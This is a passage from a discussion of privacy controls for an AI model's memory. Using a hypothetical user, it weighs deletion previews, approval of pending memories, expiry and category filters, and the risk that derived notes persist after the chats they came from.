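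Previews like the one Ohrimenko proposes require more effort from Ruth than the other remedies do. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar check when a memory is added rather than deleted, in which the new memory stays "pending" until the user approves, edits or rejects it. They also warn that more control can bring more mental work and "privacy fatigue". Ruth would soon tire of approving every entry. A preview is easier to justify when she deletes something, because she does that much less often and is already thinking about her privacy.

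Expiry and a category filter together would have helped Ruth most. The filter might have kept the diagnosis out of her assistant's memory, and expiry would eventually have removed her original message. But a filter can miss a chat, and a note can remain after the chat it came from is gone, so she would still need a complete view of the assistant's memory to find out if either had happened.
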